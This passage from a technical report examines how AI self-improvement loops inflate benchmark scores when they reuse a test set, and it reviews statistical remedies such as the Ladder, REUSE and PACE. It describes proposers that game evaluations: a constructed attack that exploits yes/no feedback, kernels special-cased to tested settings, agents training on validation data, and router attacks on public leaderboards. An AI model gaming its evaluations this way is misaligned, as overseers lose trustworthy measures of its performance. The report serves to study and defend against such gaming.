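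The model also assumes that the evaluation always omits the same qualities. If the developers instead check either reliability or readability, chosen at random after the agent has finished, each check is still incomplete, but both qualities have the same expected reward, so the agent has no reason to favour either. An unpredictable hidden setting for a kernel works similarly. This remedy covers only qualities that developers know about and can measure. It would not have helped the makers of the supervised compiler, whose test suite had no invalid programs, unless someone had thought to add some.

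Wang and Huang also argue that coverage gets worse as agents gain more tools, because the number of interactions grows faster than the number of tools. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality to check, 10 tools have 55 qualities and 20 tools have 210. Doubling the evaluation budget along with the number of tools would cover only about half as large a share of the qualities. The larger gaps for longer programs in *SpecBench* fit this argument. But a single test can check several interactions at once, as the combined database queries do, and some interactions matter far more than others. Tests that cover a small share of the qualities can therefore still cover most of what users need.

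## How repeated use of one test set inflates scores

Luck can raise the development score even when the agent is honest and the grader is correct, as with the useless edit that scored 66. The size of the false gain depends on how many candidates the loop tests and on how much their results reveal about the tasks.

### When no proposal helps

Chen and colleagues calculate the false gain for a loop in which every candidate has the same true performance as the starting system, so their scores differ only by noise. The loop scores the starting system and N candidates, and promotes a candidate whenever its score beats the incumbent's. The noise is independent across versions, has the same distribution for all of them, and never produces exact ties.

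Under this rule, the incumbent always has the highest score so far. The loop therefore promotes the i-th candidate only if its score is the highest of the first i + 1, counting the starting system. Each of these versions is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of promotion is 1/(i + 1). The expected number of promotions is the sum of these chances:

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1).

This comes to 2.9 promotions for 25 useless candidates, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000. About two of the 4.2 come from the first ten candidates, because the record becomes harder to beat with each promotion.

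Several promotions in a run are therefore weak evidence of improvement. AIDE² promoted seven of 99 proposals. If all 99 had been useless and the model's assumptions had held, about one run in nine would still have produced seven or more promotions. AIDE²'s results on the external benchmarks are much stronger evidence.

The reported gain can also be large. After 99 candidates, the incumbent has the highest of 100 scores. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, that score is on average 2.51σ above true performance. The starting system's score on average equals true performance, so the average reported gain is 2.51σ. For n pass/fail tasks and a pass rate of p, σ is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table shows the average reported gain for a pass rate of 50 per cent.

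| Pass/fail tasks | Standard deviation of one score | Average reported gain after 99 useless proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 12.5 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 1.8 points |

The false gain depends on the number of candidates the loop scores, not the number of rounds. It grows slowly, from 2.51σ with 99 candidates to about 3.24σ with 1,000. An audit on separate tasks would measure an average gain of zero, provided its errors are not biased towards the version the loop selected.

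Chen and colleagues stress that these figures are a reference point for real loops, not a bound. Real candidates usually face the same tasks as the incumbent and resemble it, so their scores share much of the same random error. Suppose a useless edit changes the outcome on only four of 100 bugs. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of about 2 points, compared with about 7 for independent scores. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the loop would promote nothing. Requiring a minimum margin also reduces promotions. But a proposer that learns from earlier results can write candidates that fit these particular tasks, so the false gain can also exceed 2.51σ. Developers can estimate the false gain in their own loop by running it with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help.

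### Three sources of false promotion

The useless-proposal model has no adaptive reuse, because the proposer ignores the scores. Its false promotions come from choosing the best of several candidates and from testing many times. Suppose a loop promotes only candidates that pass a statistical test, and a useless candidate has a 5 per cent chance of passing. With eight independent useless candidates in a round, the chance that at least one passes is 34 per cent. Over ten such rounds, it is 98 per cent. Sun and colleagues point out that both sources of false promotions would exist even if every round used fresh tasks.

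The usual remedy is to make each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the permitted chance of error by the number of tests. For 80 tests and an overall limit of 5 per cent, each test must be strict enough that a useless candidate would pass with probability 0.05/80, or one in 1,600. The chance of promoting any useless candidate is then at most 5 per cent, whether the 80 candidates are tested in one round or over 80 rounds.

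This calculation assumes that nobody used the test tasks to design the candidates. Adaptive reuse breaks that assumption. For example, if coin tosses decide the correct answers to a test of 20 yes-or-no questions, no system's expected score on new questions is above 50 per cent. The first candidate answers "yes" to everything and gets 11 right. The proposer reads in the log which 11 they were and writes a second candidate that answers "yes" to those and "no" to the other nine. The second candidate scores 20 out of 20, but its expected score on new questions is still 50 per cent.

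The loop has run two tests, so the Bonferroni limit for each is 0.025. A candidate written in advance would get all 20 answers right by luck with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, so the second candidate easily passes the corrected test. The correction fails because it counts only the candidates that the loop tested. The log could have contained any of 2²⁰ patterns of right and wrong answers, and each pattern would have led to a different second candidate. Dividing 0.05 by this number gives a limit of about one in 20 million. The probability of getting a perfect score by luck is well above this limit, so the second candidate no longer passes.

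### How feedback reveals the test set

The log in this example contains 20 bits of information about the tasks, one for each right or wrong mark. A single accept-or-reject decision contains at most one bit. Gallego uses standard statistical arguments to bound the inflation in terms of k, the total number of bits.

With k bits of feedback, a run can have at most 2ᵏ complete feedback records. Including candidates that the proposer writes partway through, the loop could test at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ different candidates. Each feedback record determines its candidate without any further reference to the test tasks, so ordinary statistics apply to each possible candidate separately. For scores between 0 and 1 on N randomly drawn tasks, the chance that a given candidate's score exceeds its true performance by more than r is at most e^(−2Nr²). Multiplying this by the number of possible candidates and setting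 the result equal to the permitted error β gives

r = √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) ).

With probability at least 1 − β, no candidate's score is inflated by more than r, even if the proposer is trying to cheat. When the amount of feedback k is large, r grows in proportion to √(k/N), where N is the number of tasks. Quadrupling the feedback therefore doubles r, while quadrupling the number of tasks halves it.

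For 99 accept-or-reject decisions on 500 tasks, with β at 5 per cent, the bound is about 27 points. This is almost five times the 5.6 points that the useless-proposal model gives for the same number of candidates and tasks.

More detailed feedback makes the bound much weaker. In Gallego's example of a ten-round search, about 530 test cases would limit inflation to a tenth of the score range if the proposer receives one bit per round. If it receives three numbers at full computer precision per round, the figure rises to about 67,000. This second figure is very pessimistic, because the formula counts every digit as useful information about the test set, and a proposer can hardly use the fifteenth digit of a running time.

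### An attack with six yes-or-no answers

Gallego also constructs an attack that comes within a constant factor of the bound. In a hypothetical example, the test set contains 48 bugs drawn at random from a pool divided equally among the 12 months of the year. Each bug report is dated, so a program can tell its month. A reference program gets half marks on every bug, for a score of 50 per cent.

The proposer first submits a program that gets full marks on January bugs, no marks on February bugs and half marks on the rest. The proposer learns only whether this program scored at least as high as the reference. If it did, the test set contains at least as many January bugs as February bugs. Five more queries compare the other pairs of months.

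| Months compared | Bugs in the test set | Answer | Month to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 6 and 3 | Yes | January |
| March and April | 2 and 5 | No | April |
| May and June | 4 and 4 | Yes | May |
| July and August | 5 and 3 | Yes | July |
| September and October | 3 and 6 | No | October |
| November and December | 5 and 2 | Yes | November |

The final program gets full marks on bugs from the six favoured months and none on the others. Those months supply 31 of the 48 test bugs but only half of all bugs, so the program scores 65 per cent on the test while its true performance is still 50 per cent.

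Six bits have therefore inflated the score by 15 points. Gallego's simulation of an attack of this size gives an average inflation of 14 points, and the bound for six bits and 48 tasks, with β at 5 per cent, is about 29 points. On 400 bugs, the same six answers would inflate the score by only about 5 points. Inflating it by 14 points would take 50 answers and 100 equally common groups of bugs.

The attack has demanding assumptions. A program must be able to recognise which group a task belongs to, and to gain exactly as much on one group as it loses on another. The groups must be equally common in the whole range of tasks, and the test set must have at least four tasks per group on average. The proposer must also compare each program with the same reference, whereas a real loop compares candidates with an incumbent that changes. This last assumption is unnecessary if the harness reports scores,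 because the proposer can then compare any two scores itself.

Some of these conditions are realistic for programs, since several of Gallego's kernels had special code for the tested settings. But a proposer that wants better programs has little reason to submit one that deliberately fails on February bugs. The theorem proves that a proposer could inflate the score this way, not that a language model will, so Gallego goes too far in presenting the theory as proof that gaming is inevitable.

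### Why observed inflation is often smaller

Real searches usually overfit much less than the worst case allows. Later checks found that this was true of human researchers working on ImageNet, a heavily reused image test, and in Kaggle's machine learning competitions. Sun and colleagues measured the inflation in a self-improvement loop. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. One version of the loop promoted whichever candidate gained most on a test set of 2,000 examples. The researchers then measured true performance on 50,000 other examples.

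Over 30 runs, this version made about 390 promotions, 75 of them false. But the test set overstated the final improvement by only 0.43 points, compared with a true improvement of 7.04 points. With 10,000 test examples, the overstatement fell to 0.15 points, though there were still 71 false promotions. Many false promotions can therefore inflate the score only slightly if each does little harm. Some of the promotions counted as false may also have been tiny real gains, since even measurements on 50,000 examples are somewhat noisy.

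Under the useless-proposal model, testing 1,600 candidates on 2,000 examples would inflate the score by roughly 1.6 to 3 points for classifiers that are right 80 to 95 per cent of the time. One likely reason for the much smaller figure is that each proposal changed at most two parts of the program, so candidates probably made mostly the same predictions as the incumbent.

In the same experiment, a Bonferroni-style rule made no false promotions at either size, although it does not correct for adaptive reuse. Adaptive reuse may have mattered little here because the proposer got its detailed feedback from a separate set of examples. The result therefore does not show that the rule would work in loops where the proposer reads the test's own logs.

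*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) offers another explanation: successful strategies in machine learning are usually short to describe. A researcher may see hundreds of scores but often keeps only a brief recipe, such as a type of model, a learning rate and a training schedule. A recipe that fits into a few words can contain only a little information about the test set.

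They tested this on eight datasets with agents based on Claude Opus. The tasks included classifying images, predicting incomes and training a small language model. An "explorer" agent repeatedly changed a training program and received its score on a validation set, which served as the reused test set. A second agent condensed each new best strategy into at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A "reproducer" agent then had to build the model from this description and the training data, without access to the explorer's code or the validation set.

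The reproducer matched the explorer's validation score to within 5 per cent, or beat it, for 38 of 41 strategies. The three failures were on two image datasets, where the short description left out necessary details. In a closer study of one language model with about 30 non-standard choices, performance held up when the description was shortened to 16 tokens but fell sharply at 8. On six datasets, reproducers given a blank description did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so general knowledge alone did not explain the later gains.

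Bertran and colleagues also tested a variant of the Ladder, a method for running competition leaderboards, in which the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far. On all eight datasets, this explorer did at least as well on unseen data as one that saw exact scores. This suggests that the search relied on differences large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer. On the five classification datasets, validation scores differed from scores on unseen data by at most 1.9 points.

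The compression test also gave the expected result when Bertran and colleagues deliberately caused overfitting. They gave explorers the validation examples, told them to maximise the validation score, and on several tasks shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The explorers trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10 per cent better than the score on unseen data. At each of those 38, reproducers with 128-token descriptions failed to match the explorer's validation score. They also failed at six of the other 64, which would be false alarms if a developer used the method to detect overfitting.

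This test detects only blatant overfitting. A reproducer without the validation examples cannot train on them, so it will almost certainly fail. The 5 per cent tolerance is also too coarse to detect modest inflation. For a model with 94 per cent accuracy, it amounts to 4.7 points, more than twice the largest gap in the yes-or-no experiment. The direct comparison with unseen data is therefore the best evidence that the ordinary searches overfitted little, and the compression results may explain why.

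The mathematics gives the explanation only limited support. For a 32-token description, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a validation set of 5,000 examples, the guarantee allows an error of about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is loose, because it counts every possible string of tokens, and only a tiny fraction of these are sensible training recipes. The guarantee also applies only to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. It fails if the language model has already learned the validation data from its own training, since that information doesn't have to pass through the short description. The explorers' gradual progress makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

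Other explanations may also be correct. Bertran and colleagues cite Horia Mania and others, who showed that reuse does less harm when the competing models make similar predictions. They also cite a reanalysis by Lennart Schneider and others, which found that overfitting is common when researchers tune a model's settings. The overfitting was usually mild, but the tuned settings sometimes did worse than simple defaults.

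A short description gives weak protection against inflated scores when the test set is small. Identifying the luckiest of 100 candidates takes fewer than seven bits. If that candidate did well because the test set happened to suit it, a reproducer could follow a short description and get the same inflated score. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 validation examples in their main experiments. With that many examples, the useless-proposal model gives a false gain of at most 1.8 points for 99 candidates. With the coding agent's 100 bugs, it gives about 12 points.

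## Limiting feedback and setting a rule for accepting changes

More test tasks reduce the false gains that come from luck, but good tasks are expensive. Developers can also keep a fixed test set useful for longer by giving the proposer less information about the results and requiring more evidence before promoting a change. Both ideas go back to work from 2015 on human analysts who test many models on the same data.

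### The reusable holdout

In *The Reusable Holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman and colleagues gave the analyst a training set to study freely and a holdout set that stays hidden. In a self-improvement loop, the proposer is the analyst, and a set of development tasks with readable logs takes the place of the training set. The method handles each candidate as follows:

1. Compute the candidate's average score on both sets.
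2. Check whether the two averages differ by more than a threshold, after adding a little random noise to the comparison.
3. If they do not, return the development average.
4. If they do, return the holdout average with some noise added, and deduct one unit from a fixed budget. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. A candidate that scores 70 on the development tasks and 68 on the holdout tasks usually gets the answer 70, which reveals only that the two scores roughly agree. If it scores 70 and 60, the answer might be 60.7. This reveals to the proposer that most of the candidate's apparent gain was overfitting, and the budget falls by one.

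The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data, and limits how much any single holdout task can affect the answers, so the proposer cannot learn much about individual tasks. With high probability, every answer is close to the candidate's true performance until the budget runs out, even if the proposer uses all earlier answers. The holdout set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates and roughly with the square root of the budget. A proposer that rarely overfits can therefore make a very large number of queries.

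### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler method for machine learning competitions, where each team keeps submitting entries and sees its best score on a leaderboard. The organiser chooses a step size η (eta) and treats each submission as follows:

1. Score the submission on the hidden test set.
2. If the score beats the published best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
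3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

A step of 5 points would have stopped the earlier attack that used the twelve months. The first program scored 53.1 per cent against a reference of 50 per cent, because the test set contained three more January bugs than February bugs. The leaderboard would still have shown 50 per cent after this and the other five comparisons, so the proposer would not have learned which months to favour.

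Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the published best can rise only about 1/η times, however many entries the team submits. A short list of which submissions raised the best score, and to what value, is enough to reconstruct the whole feedback record. There are therefore relatively few possible records, and a standard statistical bound can cover all of them at once. This guarantees that, for k submissions and n test tasks, the error in the published best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). If the leaderboard instead publishes every score, the worst-case error grows with the square root of k.

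These results describe growth, and the actual numbers can be disappointing. For 1,600 submissions and 2,000 tasks, the theorem limits the error to about 28 points at 95 per cent confidence, even with the best choice of η. Reducing the limit to 10 points takes about 44,000 tasks. The guarantee also covers only the accuracy of the best score, not whether each new record was a real improvement.

Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets the step size automatically by checking whether an improvement is statistically significant. Under a deliberate attack, scores on the ordinary leaderboard soon became badly inflated, while the Ladder's stayed nearly accurate. On real entries from a Kaggle competition, the two leaderboards were almost the same. That competition had little overfitting, so this test shows only that the Ladder did no harm there.

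A team with several accounts can collect more feedback than the Ladder allows a single account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of tasks sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same problem would arise in a loop that runs several proposers in parallel, gives each its own leaderboard and lets them share what they learn.

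### Counting every possible history

Sun and colleagues propose REUSE, a method designed for promoting candidates. The proposer can use separate development data without restriction. The only feedback it gets from the test set is which candidate, if any, the loop promoted, with no scores or logs.

To compare a candidate with the incumbent, REUSE runs both on the same tasks and ignores those where their results match. Suppose their results differ on 200 of 2,000 tasks, with the candidate succeeding on 123 and the incumbent on the other 77. If the candidate were no better, it would have at most a 50% chance of being the one that succeeded on each of these 200 tasks. The paired sign test calculates the probability of at least 123 successes in 200 at a 50% chance each, which is about 0.0007. REUSE promotes a candidate only if this probability is below a limit that depends on the round. If several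 candidates pass, it promotes the one with the largest gain.

The limit has to allow for adaptive reuse of the test tasks, since even a bare decision reveals something about them. With eight candidates in the first round, there are nine possible decisions, and each could lead the proposer to write a different set of eight candidates for the second round, so 72 candidates might face the second test, although only eight will. Over ten rounds, the number of possible candidates is about 3.5 billion, but a Bonferroni correction would count only the 80 that the loop tests.

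REUSE divides its permitted error over all the candidates that might have appeared. Let α be the permitted chance of any false promotion in the whole run, K the number of candidates per round, t the current round and p the number of promotions so far. Each comparison then receives the error budget

δ = α / [ t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1) ].

C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds had promotions. K^p is the number of ways to choose the candidates that won those promotions, and one more factor of K covers the current round. The first two terms divide the budget among rounds and numbers of promotions so that the total never exceeds α. Histories with few promotions get larger shares because there are fewer of them. For example, only one history has no promotions.

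With probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a real improvement, regardless of how long the run is or how capable the proposer is. This guarantee requires a test set drawn at random from the intended range of tasks and independent of everything the proposer starts with. It fails if the proposer's language model learned the test tasks during training, or if developers read the failures on the test set and use them to adjust the proposer's instructions.

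Half of δ goes to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the improvement. If candidate and incumbent disagree on a share d of n tasks, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is approximately

√( 2d × ln(2/δ) / n ).

The table applies this to an error level of 0.05, eight candidates per round, 2,000 tasks and 10 per cent disagreement.

| Round | Earlier promotions | Error budget per comparison | Smallest detectable gain |
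|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 2.7 points |
| 50 | 0 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.8 points |
| 50 | 3 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5.7 points |
| 200 | 3 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 6.3 points |

Between the first row and the third, the budget shrinks by a factor of about 100 billion, but the detectable gain only doubles because it depends on the logarithm of the budget. Over the 200 disagreements, a gain of 2.7 points is about 127 wins and 73 losses, and a gain of 5.7 points is about 157 wins and 43 losses.

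Sun and colleagues prove that for a broad class of rules with fixed thresholds, the threshold has to rise roughly this fast with the number of promotions. Their proof constructs a proposer that sees only whether each candidate is accepted. Each candidate combines a small real improvement with a useless feature that helps on some tasks and hurts equally on others. The proposer sizes the real improvement so that a candidate passes only if its useless feature suits the test set. Every promoted candidate is therefore a real improvement, but its promotion also reveals a useless feature that raises the test score. The proposer then submits a candidate that strengthens all of these features at once, with no further real improvement, and it passes. The proof uses scores that can take many values, so it doesn't strictly cover pass/fail tests. Like the attack with the twelve months, it also assumes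 a proposer that sets out to exploit the test.

### What the experiment with REUSE tested

Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with seven other rules on the forest-type task described earlier. They ran each rule 30 times on each size of test set, with 200 rounds per run. The table shows four of the seven rules. The promotion counts are for the smaller test set, and the last two columns give the final improvement on 50,000 separate examples.

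| Promotion rule | Promotions in 30 runs | False promotions | Final gain, 2,000 test examples | Final gain, 10,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best scorer of the round | 390 | 75 (19.2%) | 7.04 points | 7.19 points |
| Best scorer, with the proposer editing one of the four best versions | 429 | 89 (20.7%) | 6.72 points | 6.85 points |
| Paired test with 5% error per candidate | 193 | 4 (2.1%) | 6.45 points | 7.23 points |
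| Bonferroni-style test | 38 | 0 | 2.35 points | 6.90 points |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 points | 7.19 points |

REUSE matched the best final performance with about a quarter of the promotions and no false ones. On the smaller test set, it did much better than the Bonferroni-style rule, which is surprising because REUSE corrects for far more possible candidates. The difference is probably due to how the two loops used their test sets. The Bonferroni-style loop tested up to eight candidates in every round. In the REUSE loop, the proposer first improved a draft on 20,000 development examples, whose scores it could see, and the loop tested a draft only if it did clearly better there. In a follow-up with ten runs, the loop used the test set only about four times per run.

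Sun and colleagues also ran a version of REUSE that tested one candidate in every round, without such drafts. It averaged 1.0 promotions per run with 2,000 test examples and 3.3 with 10,000, compared with 1.3 and 6.5 for the Bonferroni-style rule. Most of REUSE's advantage in this experiment therefore seems to come from preparing larger improvements on development data, which a loop could also do with a Bonferroni correction. The reason to count histories is the mathematical guarantee. The experiment gives no evidence that counting them prevented false promotions, since the Bonferroni-style rule also made none.

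Sun and colleagues also compared runs with and without the test. They cut the development set to 500 examples and relaxed the first check, so that more bad drafts reached the test. In ten runs with 10,000 test examples, REUSE rejected all nine drafts that were no better than the incumbent, and all 47 drafts it promoted were real improvements. Ten runs without the test made six false promotions, the worst of which lowered performance by 0.56 points. Final performance was about the same in both sets of runs.

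REUSE can also calculate a lower bound on a run's true gain without new test data, by comparing the final system directly with the starting one. With 2,000 examples, the average bound was 3.1 points, compared with a measured gain of 7.0. With 10,000, it was 5.3, compared with 7.2. The bound was correct in all 60 runs.

All of this evidence comes from one classification task on tabular data. The proposer was a language model with 7 billion parameters, which chose from a short list of model types and settings. Agent research usually has far fewer test cases. With the coding agent's 100 bugs and 10 per cent disagreement, a candidate could win all ten disagreements and still fail in the first round, because the chance of ten heads in a row is 0.00098, above the sign test's limit of 0.00078. With 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, and the same rate of disagreement, a candidate in round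 50 after three promotions would have to win all 50 disagreements.

### Betting on the candidate

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It treats the comparison as a series of bets on the candidate, starting with a stake of 1. The loop goes through the tasks one at a time. If only the candidate succeeds, the stake grows by half, and if only the incumbent succeeds, the stake halves. Other tasks leave it unchanged. The loop promotes the candidate when the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6).

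If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet is at best fair. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5, which average to 1. By a theorem about fair games, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds no matter how often the loop checks the stake, whereas repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test raises the risk of error.

This version is weak at detecting modest improvements because its bets are large. Betting half the stake each time makes the stake grow in the long run only if the candidate wins more than about 63 per cent of the disagreements. A candidate with a true gain of 2 points and 10 per cent disagreement wins only 60 per cent of them, so the stake has a less than one-half chance of ever reaching 20, however many tasks the loop uses. With smaller bets, the test would eventually detect such a gain, but more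 slowly.

The limit of one in 20 applies to each candidate separately, so 80 useless candidates could produce four false promotions on average. The limit also assumes that the candidate was not fitted to the test tasks. In the earlier example with 20 coin-toss questions, the second candidate had read the log and won all nine disagreements with the first. PACE would promote it after the eighth win. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the guarantee does not cover the whole run and treats the effect of reuse as a question for experiments.

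Those experiments used small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, to solve school mathematics problems with an editable prompt. The loop chose among edits using 40 tasks, and the audit used 120 separate tasks. In one set of runs, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove. A loop that promoted any edit with a higher score made about three promotions per run, of which 30 to 42 per cent were false according to the audit. PACE promoted only the removal of the harmful instruction. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both loops gained 57 points, and PACE used about 18 per cent fewer evaluations.

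In other runs, the models' answers varied at random and no large improvement was available. The simple loop made 13 to 21 promotions per run, and the audit marked 72 to 100 per cent of them as false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE made fewer than one promotion per run and stayed close to its starting score.

An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did almost as well in both settings, so most of the benefit came from requiring significant evidence. Betting mainly reduced the amount of testing needed. The planted improvement was also unusually easy to detect. When ZayxShawn used a milder instruction, whose removal raised the score by about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and the simple loop gained 18, although 17 per cent of the simple loop's promotions were false.

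### An error budget with fresh tasks

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the chance of any false promotion in the whole run, as REUSE does, but avoids adaptive reuse by drawing new test tasks for each attempt. The method is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but uses a statistical test instead of a proof. The loop may use development data to choose a candidate. It then fixes the candidate and the test rule and reserves part of the error budget before collecting the test results.

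One way to divide a total error of 5 per cent is to give the kth attempt 0.05/[k(k + 1)]. The first attempt gets 2.5 per cent, the second 0.83 per cent and the tenth 0.045 per cent. These shares never add up to more than 5 per cent, so developers don't have to decide in advance how long the run will be. Rejected and interrupted attempts also use up their shares. Otherwise a loop could restart after a failure and try again with the same share.

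Using new tasks removes the need to count histories, but the loop needs many more tasks. Suppose each candidate truly gains 2 points and disagrees with the incumbent on 10 per cent of tasks. By a standard approximation, an 80 per cent chance of promotion requires about 2,000 fresh tasks on the first attempt and 4,300 on the tenth, with about 35,000 needed across all ten. With REUSE and eight candidates per round, a single set of about 16,000 tasks would lower the smallest detectable gain in round 50, after three promotions, to 2 points.

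The mathematics also holds for new random draws from a fixed pool of tasks, even when some tasks repeat. The result then covers only average performance on that pool, so a candidate that had memorised the pool would pass. Wu and colleagues state this limit.

The barriers around the grader and the test data must also protect the statistical test and the record of the error budget. If a candidate could reset the count of attempts, the total error would no longer stay below 5 per cent, even if each test was correct. The same is true of REUSE.

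Wu and colleagues tried the full procedure on an image classifier with two candidates. The loop accepted the first and rejected the second, which it had trained from the first. This shows that the procedure can run, but two attempts are too few to estimate its error rate. The guarantee is also narrower than Schmidhuber's, because it covers only the candidate's average score on a stated range of tasks.

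### Several scores instead of one

The Ladder reveals little because only a new best score changes what the proposer sees. But many benchmarks report more than one score, such as scores for separate subjects, cost and safety. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) ask how much larger the test set must be when a benchmark reports several scores.

If users can weight the criteria as they like and the leaderboard must give an accurate best score for any weighting, many more submissions can become the best in some respect, and the leaderboard reveals something new with each one. For example, one version of a coding agent may be best for a customer who wants cheap repairs, another for one who wants fast repairs, and a third for one who cares about both.

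For a fixed number of criteria, the test set must grow with the logarithm of the number of submissions k, as it does with a single score. If the number of criteria is at least a constant times log k, the test set must grow with the square root of k. Going from 1,000 to a million submissions doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by about 32. The theorem gives growth rates but no practical constants, so developers can't use it to calculate how many criteria are too many.

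Hiding the scores and naming only the winner does not avoid the problem when there are many criteria. In Allouah and Duchi's proof, the proposer submits two entries and picks a weighting under which no earlier entry can win. One entry's score depends on an unknown property of the tasks, and the other's is a number the proposer has chosen. The proposer learns from the winner which score is larger, and can narrow down the unknown value by repeating this with other numbers.

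Allouah and Duchi also attacked four real benchmarks for language models. They took two models with different strengths and created thousands of routers, programs that send each question to one of the two models according to a random rule. They submitted the routers, kept those that looked good in the feedback, and combined these by majority vote into a final router. The table shows how often, in 250 trials, the final router was a false winner, meaning that it ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. In the first condition, the attacker saw an overall score only when it was a new best. In the second, the attacker saw a router's scores on every task unless an earlier entry was at least as good on all tasks and better on one.

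| Benchmark | False winners with one overall score | False winners with scores for each task |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |

No final router ranked first on held-out questions in any trial. Reporting a score for each task made the attack more successful on every benchmark, but it often succeeded with a single score too, partly because this leaderboard revealed every new record, however small. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell to 8.4 per cent with a single score and 66.8 per cent with a score for each task. This supports the Ladder's use of a minimum step.

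The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the other benchmarks, far more than most self-improvement loops make. It was also deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development causes the same problem. A loop that reports separate scores can reduce the risk by fixing their weighting before the run and using only the weighted total to decide which changes to accept.

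### What silence costs the proposer

A proposer that gets only a rejection can't tell whether its candidate narrowly missed the threshold or broke half the tasks. In round 50 of the worked example, a real gain of 3 points would usually get the same rejection as a harmful edit, so the proposer may abandon a good idea. It also can't see which repairs failed, and that is often the most useful information for writing the next edit.

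The experiments so far suggest that limiting feedback can have little effect on final performance. REUSE reached the same final performance as rules that gave the proposer every test score, and the agents that Bertran and colleagues restricted to yes-or-no answers did as well as those that received exact scores. In both cases, however, the proposer had plenty of other data to learn from. The REUSE proposer received its accuracy on the 20,000 development examples and its error rates on 14 subsets of them, and lacked feedback only from the promotion test.

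Developers with only 100 bugs can't easily separate learning from testing. If they set aside 50 bugs for promotion decisions, and the candidate and current version get different results on 10 per cent of them, only about five comparisons are useful. PACE requires at least eight wins, so the candidate could not pass, and REUSE is even stricter. If they keep all 100 bugs for testing, the proposer has no failures to study.

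Designers could give the proposer a little more feedback and count the extra information. Suppose REUSE added one bit to each rejection, such as "close" or "not close". In round 50, after three promotions, there would have been 46 rejections, so the number of possible histories would be 2⁴⁶ times as large. By the same formula, the smallest detectable gain would rise from 5.7 to about 8.0 points, and keeping it at 5.7 would take roughly twice as many tasks. Sun and colleagues mention rounded scores as a possible extension but have not tested them.

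Combining several edits before each test requires fewer tests. In the first round of the worked example, the smallest detectable gain is 2.7 points, so five edits that each gain 1 point would all fail separately. Together they would probably pass if their gains add up and the disagreement rate stays near 10 per cent. The REUSE experiment worked much like this, with an average gain of about 2.2 points per promotion, compared with 0.5 when the loop promoted the best scorer of each round. When edits are tested together, the guarantee covers only the combination, which may include a harmful edit whose effect the others outweigh. Developers can look for such edits by removing them one at a time on the development tasks.

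## Renewing test sets: what it fixes and what it costs

REUSE keeps a fixed test set useful for longer by restricting what the proposer learns from it. Developers can also replace the set, so that what the proposer learned about the old tasks is no longer useful. This only helps if the replacement tasks are new to everything that shaped the candidate, including the models in the loop and the people who run it.

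### Three senses of "fresh"

A task is fresh to the loop if neither its contents nor any result on it influenced the candidate. It is fresh to the training data if no model in the loop was trained on the task, its answer or a close copy of either. It is fresh to the people who tune the system if they have not used results on it to write the proposer's instructions, set a threshold or choose which run to keep.

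A test task can be fresh to the improvement loop but not to the language model or the developers. Suppose the developers of the coding agent set aside 100 bugs that a popular open-source project repaired in 2023. The loop never touches them, but the language model may have been trained on the repairs. The developers then switch to bugs that customers reported last week, which no model has trained on. They run the loop, look at the final agent's score on these bugs, adjust the proposer's instructions and start again from the original agent. After five runs, they keep the best result. The bugs were fresh to the model and to each run of the loop, but the developers used them to select among runs, just as a loop selects among candidates.

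Freshness also depends on the version under test. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) points out that a sample stops being fresh for a candidate once someone has used its results to modify that candidate. If developers use version 7's failures on new bugs to write version 8, they need different bugs to test version 8. Lonkar recommends logging which version ran on which tasks and whether the proposer saw the results.

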